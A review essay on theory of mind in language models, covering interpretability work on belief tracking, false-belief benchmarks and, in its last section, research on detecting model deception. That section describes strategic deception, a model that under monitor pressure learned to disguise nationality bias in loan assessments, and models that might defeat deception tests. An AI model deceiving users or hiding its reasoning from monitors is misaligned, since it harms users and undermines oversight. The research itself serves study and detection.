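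Low correlations can have more mundane causes, though, such as differences in difficulty. Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues, in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*, mention a sarcasm task that only 41% of children aged 7.5 to 11.5 solved. Suppose 90% of the same children pass an easier task. Even if everyone who understands the sarcasm also passes the easier task, the correlation between the two results can't exceed 0.28. Tasks also differ in how much vocabulary, memory and attention they require. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, complain that researchers have concentrated on whether people have the concepts and neglected how well they use them.

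The scans and the correlations are also compatible because, as with language models, a mechanism that works about equally well in everyone adds little to the differences between people's scores.

Schaafsma and colleagues (2015), in *Deconstructing and reconstructing theory of mind*, consider the term "theory of mind" too vague to be useful to neuroscientists. They propose breaking the concept into basic processes and then rebuilding it from those. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, write that psychologists still disagree about whether theory of mind is a single entity.

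### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that broad domains of human cognition reappear in language models. The researchers tested six open models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. Neuroscientists have linked each of these domains to its own network in the human brain.

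Every problem came in two versions with different correct answers. "Ali just won the competition" should lead to "joyful", for example, and "Ali just lost the competition" to "sad". The researchers kept only problems where the model got both versions right. They then gave each neuron a score for each task. (A neuron here is one unit in the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) The score for neuron $i$ is

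$$(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

The bracket is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two versions. The other term, the gradient, measures how much a slight change in the neuron's activation would change the model's preference for the correct answer. A neuron whose activation is 3 for "won" and 1 for "lost", with a gradient of 0.5, scores 1. If its activation had no effect on the answer, it would score 0, however much it differed between the two versions. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of activation patching for every neuron at once.

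For each task, Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of neurons on both by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The four domains mostly used the same middle and late layers, but different neurons within them.

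The researchers also tested whether these neurons affected the model's answers. They identified the top neurons for one task, then ran the model on another task and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks outside it |
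|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks make up 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within the four domains. If each domain counts equally, the average loss is about 19 points. Social reasoning has the smallest loss by far, and its advantage over the other domains was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Social tasks lost 3.7 points when the researchers disturbed neurons from other domains, about half of what they lost when the neurons came from other social tasks (p = 0.146). The overlap between social tasks was significantly higher than chance grouping would produce, so the domain probably has some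 internal unity, but the causal evidence for it is weak.

The evidence that language is separate from reasoning is much better. Disturbing the language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and vice versa, which is a double dissociation. In one demonstration, Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band changes after days in a hot car. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when they disabled its language neurons, and it wrote well-formed sentences with the wrong physics when they disabled its physical-reasoning neurons.

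### Could the problems' wording explain the result?

Social problems are about people and feelings, while physical ones are about objects and materials, so the model may have neurons for these subjects rather than for kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions right on 77% of the language problems but on only 3% to 9% of the problems in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. It usually chose the same answer for both versions. Language was still separate from the other domains, but the three kinds of reasoning were no longer clearly separate from each other. The problems and the method alone therefore don't explain the pattern in the larger models. GPT-2 is less convincing as a control for word meaning. A model that simply associated "won" with "joyful"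 would react to the difference between the two versions without reasoning about anyone's mind. GPT-2 barely reacted to that difference, which attribution patching depends on.

The other control addresses wording more directly. A clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by their shared neurons. These groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of the problems' text instead, the best of four text measures scored 0.39. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than their text similarity predicted, although the difference was fairly small with the most sophisticated text measure.

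These comparisons didn't control for the answers to the problems. The researchers calculated each neuron's score at the last token before the answer, where neurons that promote particular words are likely to matter. All three emotion tasks end in words for feelings, so some of their overlap may come from neurons that help the model write such words. This can't be the whole explanation, because sums in digits and sums spelled out in words also shared neurons. But for the social tasks, nobody has separated the neurons that help write the answer from those that help with the reasoning. A better test would use the same answers in different domains. For example, "box" could be the answer both to where Sally will look and to where a ball will roll.

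### How far do four domains get us?

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks from the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons. For two social tasks, the figure is about 16%. Most of a task's top neurons are therefore not on the list for another typical task in the same domain. The domains aren't fully separate either, since tasks from different domains share about 6% of their top neurons, roughly 60 times what two random lists would. When the lists are widened to the top 5% of neurons, the domains become less distinct, with an overlap of 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Some of this convergence is a mathematical effect of longer lists.

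Han and colleagues chose the domains before looking at the models. The clustering partly addresses this objection, since the algorithm grouped the tasks without being given their domains. But it had to produce four groups, and the researchers had picked the tasks to represent four domains, so the result doesn't show whether a model would divide a broader range of tasks the same way.

The social domain is also much wider than theory of mind as Saxe and Powell would draw it. Its nine tasks were:

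- three about emotions, such as how Wei feels after Ali praises or shames him in front of the class
- two about norms, such as whether it is moral to let a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake
- two about relationships, such as whether Ali is Wei's boss if he gives Wei orders
- one about goals, such as what Ali wants if he goes to the gym every day
- one about beliefs, such as whether Ali, who is in a bakery and sees a candle inside, believes or doubts that it is there

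None of the tasks was a classic false-belief test. In the bakery example, Ali's belief agrees with what he can see, so a model can answer without separating his view from the facts. Saxe and Powell's results give some reason to expect that even people use different mechanisms to reason about beliefs and feelings, although the study tested bodily sensations rather than emotions. Mixing beliefs and feelings could be one reason the social effect was so small. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has used brain scans to check whether many of their tasks activate the networks they were assigned to.

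Deception and persuasion were not among the 46 tasks either. Han and colleagues suggest that models keep domains apart to stop different computations from interfering with one another, and that predicting the next word often requires several domains at once. Their example is a detective novel, where the reader has to combine logic, motives and the path of a bullet. Deception may be similar, since a false story about a broken machine has to fit how machines work and what the listener knows, and be in good English. If so, deception would draw on several domains without being a domain itself, much as Anderson's account of neural reuse would predict. Attribution patching could test this, for instance with pairs of problems that differ only in whether a speaker has a reason to mislead.

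### When the localizer finds the wrong units

Other researchers have applied the neuroscientists' localizers to models directly, with less success. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used 10 false-belief and 10 false-photograph stories to find theory-of-mind units in 11 language models. They compared hard sums with easy ones to find units for mathematics. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and tested the models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks.

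Removing the theory-of-mind units didn't harm performance significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. On all three benchmarks, removing the mathematics units harmed performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units. A localizer of this kind would be a poor safety tool for disabling a model's theory of mind, since removing the mathematics units might work better.

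The likely reason is that a contrast localizer finds units that respond differently to the two conditions, whether or not they affect the answer. Attribution patching also uses the gradient to estimate each unit's effect on the answer. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their small sets of stories also contributed to the problem. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the localizer than against a theory-of-mind mechanism.

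In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues used localizers on a model they had trained to behave more like a brain. They arranged its units on a flat sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond similarly. Regions formed for language, for demanding mental work such as arithmetic, and for theory of mind. They measured selectivity with d′, the difference between two average responses in units of their typical spread. It was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for demanding work and 0.15 for theory of mind. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, these correspond to AUCs of about 0.84, 0.65 and 0.54, so the theory-of-mind region's responses separate its two kinds of story barely better than chance, which is 0.5.

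The comparison is somewhat unfair to theory of mind. The language localizer contrasts real sentences with lists of made-up words, which differ in many ways, while false-belief and false-photograph stories differ in very few. This may explain some of the gap. AlKhamissi and colleagues showed that suppressing the model's face region nearly eliminated its ability to identify faces but largely spared its ability to identify other objects. They report no such experiment for theory of mind.

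### Understanding people and understanding what they mean

When a dinner guest says "It's getting late", the host has to work out that she wants to leave. Linguists call this kind of understanding pragmatics. In people, its link to theory of mind depends on the task and on age. According to *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, theory of mind helps children of eight or nine understand metaphors, and matters less as they grow older. *The Ability of Patients With Schizophrenia to Comprehend and Produce Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Intentions* reports that theory of mind helped explain how well patients handled deceit but not how well they handled irony.

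In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for the same link in language models. Across 48 models, average scores on theory-of-mind and pragmatics tests correlated at 0.68. That is ordinary, since Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks of all kinds. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did, but that comparison didn't control for reasoning ability.

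Their experiments on the models' internal units are more informative. They used much larger localizers than Jamaa and colleagues, with 100 new stories per condition about false beliefs, economic games, moral intentions and communication. In 20 models, they disabled up to 1% of units and compared the effect with disabling the same number of units that didn't distinguish the stories. Averaged over all models and localizers, disabling the theory-of-mind units hurt both theory of mind and pragmatics more than disabling the comparison units did. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that the two skills rely on some of the same units.

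The evidence for selectivity is weak because the damage to pragmatics was not reliably greater than the damage to general language tasks. Most of the effect came from the localizers for false beliefs and economic games. The communication localizer, which had the model judge whether a remark was literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, did not have the predicted effect. It was the only localizer that dealt directly with deceit, although it concerned recognizing deceit rather than deceiving.

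Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested some of the models on entity tracking, or following where things are as a text describes changes. Disabling the units found by the false-belief and economic-game localizers harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. A false-belief story partly tests entity tracking, because the reader has to follow the ball from the basket to the box. The shared units may therefore track where things are, whether or not anyone in the story has a belief about them.

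## How does a model keep track of what someone believes?

A language model may read, "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." To answer questions about both the cup and Anna's belief, it has to keep the two colours apart. This is only a small part of theory of mind, but researchers have traced it in unusual detail, so it is a good test of whether a model has machinery just for thinking about minds.

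According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two models with about 7 billion parameters each in 2024. Linear probes on the models' activations could separately identify what the main character believed and what the reader knew to be true. But probes can't show how a model finds the right answer when asked, so later researchers intervened on the activations.

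### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests models on short stories about people filling containers. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B, and the researchers repeated them on a larger and a smaller model.

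A model processes the story before it receives the question. Prakash and colleagues found that it labels information as it reads and looks it up later, a process they call a lookback. The payload is the information the model will need, and the address is a label next to it. The pointer is a copy of that label later in the text, where the model needs the payload. Attention heads match the pointer to the address and bring the payload to that point, much as a library user finds a book by matching a shelf mark copied from the catalogue.

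The labels are called ordering IDs, and they record only whether something came first or second in the story. The model answers the question about Carla in four steps:

1. It labels Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second character, the second object and the second drink.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", where they form an address. The payload next to them is the label "second drink".
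3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the last token of the prompt receives pointers to the second character and the second object. These match the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer. It matches the same label at the word "coffee", and the model retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

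An activation-patching experiment supports this account. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle, then copied the last token's activations from that story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" instead of "coffee", so by then the activations contained the word itself. But between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Carla's drink comes first in the second story, so the copied activations encoded "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. Copying the word "tea" could not have had this effect. The result also did not depend on searching for a suitable subspace, since copying all of the token's activations worked too.

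The visibility lookback tracks whether one character can see what another does. In the basic story, Bob cannot know what is in Carla's cup, so the correct answer about what he believes is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model attaches a label to that sentence, and later tokens use a copy of the label to retrieve information about Carla. The researchers took the activations for this sentence from a story where Bob could see Carla and copied them into one where he couldn't. This changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations for the question instead worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, they had to copy both, as expected if a pointer in the question has to match an address in the sentence. They have not fully identified the information retrieved (the payload), but it may be the ordering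 ID of the person being watched.

Each experiment used 80 questions that the model had already answered correctly, and the stories all came from one simple template. Since each character fills a different container, a character's belief is either true or missing, never false. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, an existing set of theory-of-mind stories.

Only the visibility lookback in this mechanism concerns what someone can know. A model could use the binding and answer lookbacks to recall which guest ordered which dish, and earlier researchers had found ordering IDs in models tracking only objects and their properties. This may be why Tsvilodub and colleagues found that disabling units for false beliefs also made models worse at tracking where things are.

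### A slot for the colour and a router for the question

Anna's belief about the cup is false, so the model has to choose between two colours for the same object. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for where this choice happens in open models from three families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace to control a model's answer.

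The researchers began at the colour word, where they trained a subspace to control what the model says about Anna's belief. Swapping in the contents of that subspace from a story with a different colour changed the answer. The same swap had 89% to 95% as much effect on questions about the cup's real colour. A subspace specific to beliefs would have had little effect there. A subspace trained on the real colour transferred to belief questions about as well, though slightly less in one model (85%). The figure for a random subspace was about 3%. The model therefore seems to store believed and real colours in the same kind of place, which Steele and colleagues call a value slot, and nothing in the slot marks a colour as a belief.

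At the same colour word, a linear probe could classify with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But that information isn't in the subspace that controls the answer, so the probe alone would have given a different impression.

A model can also fill the slot in two ways. The story about Anna states her belief. In another kind of story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so a reader has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. Steele and colleagues call a stated belief "asserted" and one like Carol's "derived". They trained a subspace on one kind of belief and measured how well it controlled the other, as a share of its effect on the kind it was trained on. In base models, which have had no training as assistants, the share was 0.74 to 0.97. In an assistant version of the Qwen model,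 it was 0.89 when the subspace was trained on derived beliefs and tested on asserted ones, but only 0.47 the other way.

Stated and derived beliefs overlap heavily, but only derived beliefs depend on what the character could see. Swapping which painter Carol sees changed the answer about 99% of the time, whereas a sentence about what Anna could see left her stated belief unchanged in at least 95% of cases. Steele and colleagues think that a lookback of the kind Prakash and colleagues describe fills the slot for derived beliefs, but they didn't locate this step inside the model.

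The model separates belief from reality at the last token of the prompt. After the story about Anna, the prompt "The cup is" usually makes the model answer "red", the real colour. The researchers took a subspace at that token and replaced its contents with those from an unrelated text, for example one in which someone believes that a bowl is green. The model then answered "blue", which is what Anna believes, rather than "green", so the subspace does not carry a colour. This worked in every case, and so did the reverse, where contents from a text about reality switched the answer from the believed colour to the real one. Steele and colleagues call the subspace a router, because it selects which of the stored colours the model reads out.

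The model has separate routers for belief and reality, rather than one router with two settings. The two subspaces are nearly at right angles (their largest cosine similarity was 0.19 to 0.28), and neither router had more than 28% of the other's effect. The model also depends on both routers. When the researchers removed the belief router from OLMo-2 during an ordinary run, accuracy on belief questions fell from 95.6% to zero. Removing the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%, while removing a random subspace changed almost nothing. These removal results address much of the concern that the search had found something like Sutter and colleagues' false "carry" variable, which the model hardly depended on.

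One check failed in the Qwen models. Transplanting a belief signal into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. The transplants may therefore push the activations slightly outside their normal range. Steele and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the router is the pointer in a lookback.

### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

A cup that isn't green can be green in someone's beliefs, in a painting, in the past, or in a situation that could have happened but didn't. Linguists disagree about how much these cases have in common. Formal semantics, which uses logic to study meaning, treats them separately because they permit different inferences. For example, if Anna believes that Mark Twain wrote a book, it doesn't follow that she believes Samuel Clemens wrote it, although they are the same man. Gilles Fauconnier's theory of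 mental spaces treats all the cases as one operation. Phrases such as "Anna believes" or "in the painting" open a space, or partial context, in which familiar things can have different properties.

Language models seem closer to Fauconnier's view. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) trained a router on one type of space, such as hypothetical situations, and applied it unchanged to beliefs, fiction and the past. They measured the result with a transfer index, which is 0 if the router does no better than a random subspace on the new type and 1 if it does as well as on its own type. For example, if the router changes 100% of answers on its own type and 83% on the others, while a random subspace changes 38%, the index is (83 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about 0.73.

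Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. The index was 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89 in three models with about 3 billion parameters, so two of them only just reached the threshold on average, and some of their individual runs fell below it. Routers trained on paintings also transferred less well than the others. Still, the sharing was far above chance, and it extended to a type of space the researchers added later. A router trained on the past changed 81% to 90% of answers about the future, compared with about 30% for a random subspace.

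Belief did not stand out among these spaces. Some types formed groups, with paintings, films and dreams close together, but belief was no further from hypothetical situations than from other types. The comparison is rough because each group contained only two or three types.

The selectivity test requires that tasks outside a label do not use the same parts as tasks under it. But a model processes an object's colour "in the painting" in much the same way as the colour Anna believes the object has, even though a painting has no mind. The unit these experiments have found is therefore broader than theory of mind, something like the ability to keep several versions of the world apart. Disabling it to stop a model from tracking users' beliefs would probably also damage the model's understanding of novels, plans and history.

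Belief may still have its own router setting within this shared format. The model can answer about Anna's belief or about the real cup, and researchers can disable either ability without disabling the other. Models also seem to form new routers for combinations of spaces. A past belief, such as "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", uses the same slot as a present belief, with a transfer of 0.90, but the routers for past and present beliefs had no effect on each other. In one 14-billion-parameter model, a belief about someone else's belief also had its own router.

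It is unclear how far this separates belief from fiction. Steele and colleagues trained the belief router on contrasts between belief and reality, so it may represent only "not reality". That would explain both why it differs from the reality router and why routers for other spaces work on beliefs. The researchers leave open whether two spaces such as belief and fiction have separate routers. A story with three colours could help settle this. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue, a painting shows it as green, and it is really red. If transplanting the belief router always produced "blue" and never "green", belief would have its own setting.

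The evidence for sharing across spaces comes from small models and short template sentences, mostly about colours. The experiments on belief and reality used somewhat larger models, but they test only whether a model tracks who believes what, not whether it can predict what Anna will do, what she wants or how she feels.

Storing a fact and using it can depend on different parts of the activations. In another experiment from the work on mental spaces, the prompt included a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In the Qwen model, intervening on one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never who received the object. Intervening on a second subspace always changed who received the object but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clear in a second model. If beliefs work the same way, asking a model what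 someone believes won't show whether it will use that belief when it acts.

### Do models pass false-belief tests for the right reasons?

Before anyone had traced these mechanisms, researchers argued about what a model's answers to false-belief tests showed. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well on such tests as nine-year-olds. In one story, a bag holds popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label, and the model correctly predicts that she expects chocolate. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the story so that Sam should no longer expect chocolate, but the model still predicted that she would.

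| Change to the story | Probability the model gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam it contains popcorn, and she believes him | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but can't multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorized answers rather than learned to multiply.

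The failures don't show which step went wrong, though. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories one piece at a time. They found models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model that misses this inference could have a working value slot and router and still put the wrong belief in the slot.

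*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites two criteria that François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020 for a valid test. The test must require people to distinguish someone else's mental state from their own knowledge, and must rule out simpler explanations, such as matching keywords. Steele and colleagues designed their stories to meet the second criterion. Each story about belief and reality mentions two colours in random order, so a model can't succeed by repeating the only colour mentioned or the last one. On their stories about painters, models with about 3 billion parameters generally failed, 7-billion-parameter models from three families succeeded, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes.

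Passing a test without writing out any reasoning about beliefs does not by itself show that a model is using a shortcut. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that small models reached high accuracy after reinforcement learning while their written reasoning became shorter and less meaningful, and suggests that models may solve current benchmarks without simulating mental states in a human-like way. But the models that Prakash and colleagues studied tracked beliefs in their activations even though they answered without writing any reasoning first.

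Models perform less impressively when they have to infer what a character knows. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open models stories in which someone moves an object while another character is either present or away. For 14 of the models, predictions about where the character would think the object was depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The best model was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Models ten times larger were about 8 percentage points more accurate. The researchers didn't test the leading closed models, which they thought might do better.

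Wording also affected the answers. Both people and models chose the object's old location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the move. Writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or false beliefs, so models could learn this habit from text alone. The size of the effect in people was about in the middle of the range for models. A benchmark that always asks what someone "thinks" will therefore partly measure sensitivity to that word.

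### Predicting someone and responding to them

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they test only whether a model can predict someone's behaviour. They call this ability literal theory of mind, and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to that behaviour. In people the two usually go together, but the researchers found that models can have one without the other.

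The simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point and a loss loses 1. Llama-2-70B correctly predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves, yet it scored 0.97 points per round below perfect play, barely better than choosing at random, which would score 1 point below. A newer model trained to reason predicted only 63.7% of the moves but scored just 0.07 points per round below perfect play.

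This resembles a double dissociation between prediction and action, but it compares two different models, each with separate prompts for predicting and playing, so it is weaker evidence than an intervention within one model. Playing the game well also doesn't require understanding minds. A simple program that learned from past moves predicted 97.4% of them and fell only 0.08 points short of perfect play, so the game would fail Quesque and Rossetti's second criterion. Riemer and colleagues reply, in effect, that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, not how a model solves it. That definition is enough to judge a model as a partner in this game, but not to predict how it will handle a person whose beliefs it has to infer.

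Newer models do much better on some tests. People who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that someone who doesn't know will look there, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 showed no such bias. It gave a probability of about 100% to the location where the character in the story believed the object was. GPT-4o gave that location a probability of 43% to about 77%, depending on the version of the story.

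GPT-5 can also influence what characters believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) turned false-belief stories into planning tasks. The model has to make a character believe something by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms, rather than say what the character believes. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of producing a false belief were about an eighth of the odds of answering the matching questions correctly. For GPT-5, the researchers found no significant difference between the two, although they used a strict threshold. GPT-5's success varied more than people's when the setting of the same task changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding. By Ullman's argument, a general skill shouldn't depend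 on such details.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tested whether models can allow for what a partner doesn't know. Two players, each with a profession, must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For a chef and a gardener, the list might be "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". When each knows the other's profession, "herbs" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows, the chef should choose "spade", since the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, the researchers expect both to choose "time", which has nothing to do with either profession.

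Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect when at least one player knew the other's profession. When just one player knew, most of the other 13 models made the expected choice in only 20% to 30% of games. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. Across the models, these failures usually happened because a player chose the word for its own profession. Llama-3-70B could already answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believed was in Carla's cup, so choosing an action that takes someone else's ignorance into account is apparently harder than reporting that ignorance.

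## Is deception one thing inside a model?

People use the word "deception" for several kinds of behaviour, and researchers often train a detector on one kind and test it on another. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a parcel that burned in a warehouse fire.

| Term | Meaning | An example that doesn't fit the next term |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | A statement that isn't true | The shop's records are wrong, so the chatbot says the parcel is on its way. It believes this, so it isn't lying. |
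| Lie | A statement the speaker believes to be false | The records mention the fire, and the chatbot still says the parcel is on its way. Its statement isn't a misleading truth, because it isn't true. |
| Misleading truth | A true statement that gives a false impression | "There was a problem with your parcel, but we deliver most orders within two days." This mentions the problem, so it doesn't conceal it. |
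| Concealment | Leaving a known fact out of a report that ought to include it | The chatbot lists the customer's orders and omits the fire, because its training rewarded short, cheerful reports. It isn't trying to make the customer believe anything. |
| Strategic deception | Systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome | The chatbot hides the fire so that the customer won't ask for a refund. It would mention the fire to someone who couldn't claim one. |

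A lie can even be true by accident, if the chatbot believes the parcel has burned but says it is on its way, and the parcel is in fact on its way.

The definition of strategic deception comes from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), which draws on Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023). The 2025 paper focuses on strategic deception because a model that deceives strategically might also try to defeat the tests meant to catch it, whereas developers can measure a habit such as flattery from a model's behaviour and train it away.

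Smith and colleagues separate habit from strategy with a scale borrowed from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by looking like a twig. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, where it plays instead of relieving itself. The dog has misled its owner, but perhaps only out of habit. A poker player bluffs to make the other players believe something false. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation.

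Some models are easy to place on this scale. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. A model that assessed loan applications is harder to place. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess the second, because the training was so narrow.

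They expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms inside a model. If they are right, "deception" in the broad sense fails the shared-mechanism test, though strategic deception might still pass it.

### Labelling examples without knowing what a model believes

To test a deception detector, researchers need clear examples of both deception and honesty. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough of them, because the right label depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

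Many examples come from stories in which a model has a reason to lie. In one story from the MASK benchmark, the model guards secret documents under the White House. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it was, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to a president. When they asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

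A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying it was Qwen even when they pressed it. If Gemini had come to believe this, its answer was false but not a lie. In another test, a user asked for a single-letter answer and said that a correct one would help them build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong letter but then explained that it had done so to obstruct the user, so this may not count as deception.

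Researchers can make a good guess at what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then infer what it believes from what it does. With language models, they are unsure about both the wants and the beliefs. In a plain conversation, the model also takes no action that they could compare with its words, whereas a person might reveal a lie by taking a biscuit from a cupboard they had just said was empty.

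To avoid the problem, researchers can look for statements the model believes to be false and ignore its intentions. Such statements are easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. This approach would also miss a chatbot that left the fire out of its list, unless someone then asked it about the parcel. Researchers can also use a model's written reasoning, which sometimes states outright that it intends to deceive. Labels based on such statements are reliable, but a detector trained on them may only learn to recognize deception that the model has put into words.

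These doubts make either result of an experiment hard to interpret. If a detector works on one dataset but fails on another, the model may have several mechanisms for deception, or one of the datasets may contain no deception. If the detector works on both, it may be detecting something else they share, such as fiction.

### The search for lying in the human brain

With people, an experimenter can at least arrange for a participant to know the truth and to gain by hiding it. According to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, people correctly tell a stranger's lies from truths only about 54% of the time, and police officers and judges do no better. This poor accuracy led to interest in brain scans, and by 2014 lawyers had tried at least three times to have them admitted as evidence in American courts.

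Some studies suggest that different lies involve different processes. In *The Neural Correlates of Identity Faking and Concealment*, Ding, Du and colleagues (2012) showed participants names and asked them either to hide their own identity or to fake another. Concealment raised activity in the right insula and in part of the frontal lobe on both sides of the brain, while faking raised it in other areas. However, each result comes from comparing a task with a control condition, and two tasks can differ from a control in different areas without differing reliably from each other.

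Kim and Kim (2021), in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, studied lies that benefit both the liar and the listener. In a region at the front of the brain, activity during these lies looked more like activity during selfish lies in some people and more like activity during altruistic lies in others. An observer would have seen the same behaviour in both groups.

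*Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful study for comparison with language models. It uses a game in which a participant sees two ways of dividing money, for example $10 for the participant and $7 for a partner, or the reverse. The participant sends the partner a message such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", which is either true or a lie, and the partner chooses an option without seeing the amounts. A control game has the same players and payoffs, but the message is "I prefer that you choose option A", so the participant can be just as selfish but has no opportunity to lie.

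The researchers trained a classifier on scans from 33 people playing the first game. It distinguished lying from honesty 78.8% of the time in people it hadn't been trained on. Applied unchanged to the control game, it distinguished selfish choices from generous ones 69.7% of the time. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent signature of lying therefore also accompanies ordinary selfishness.

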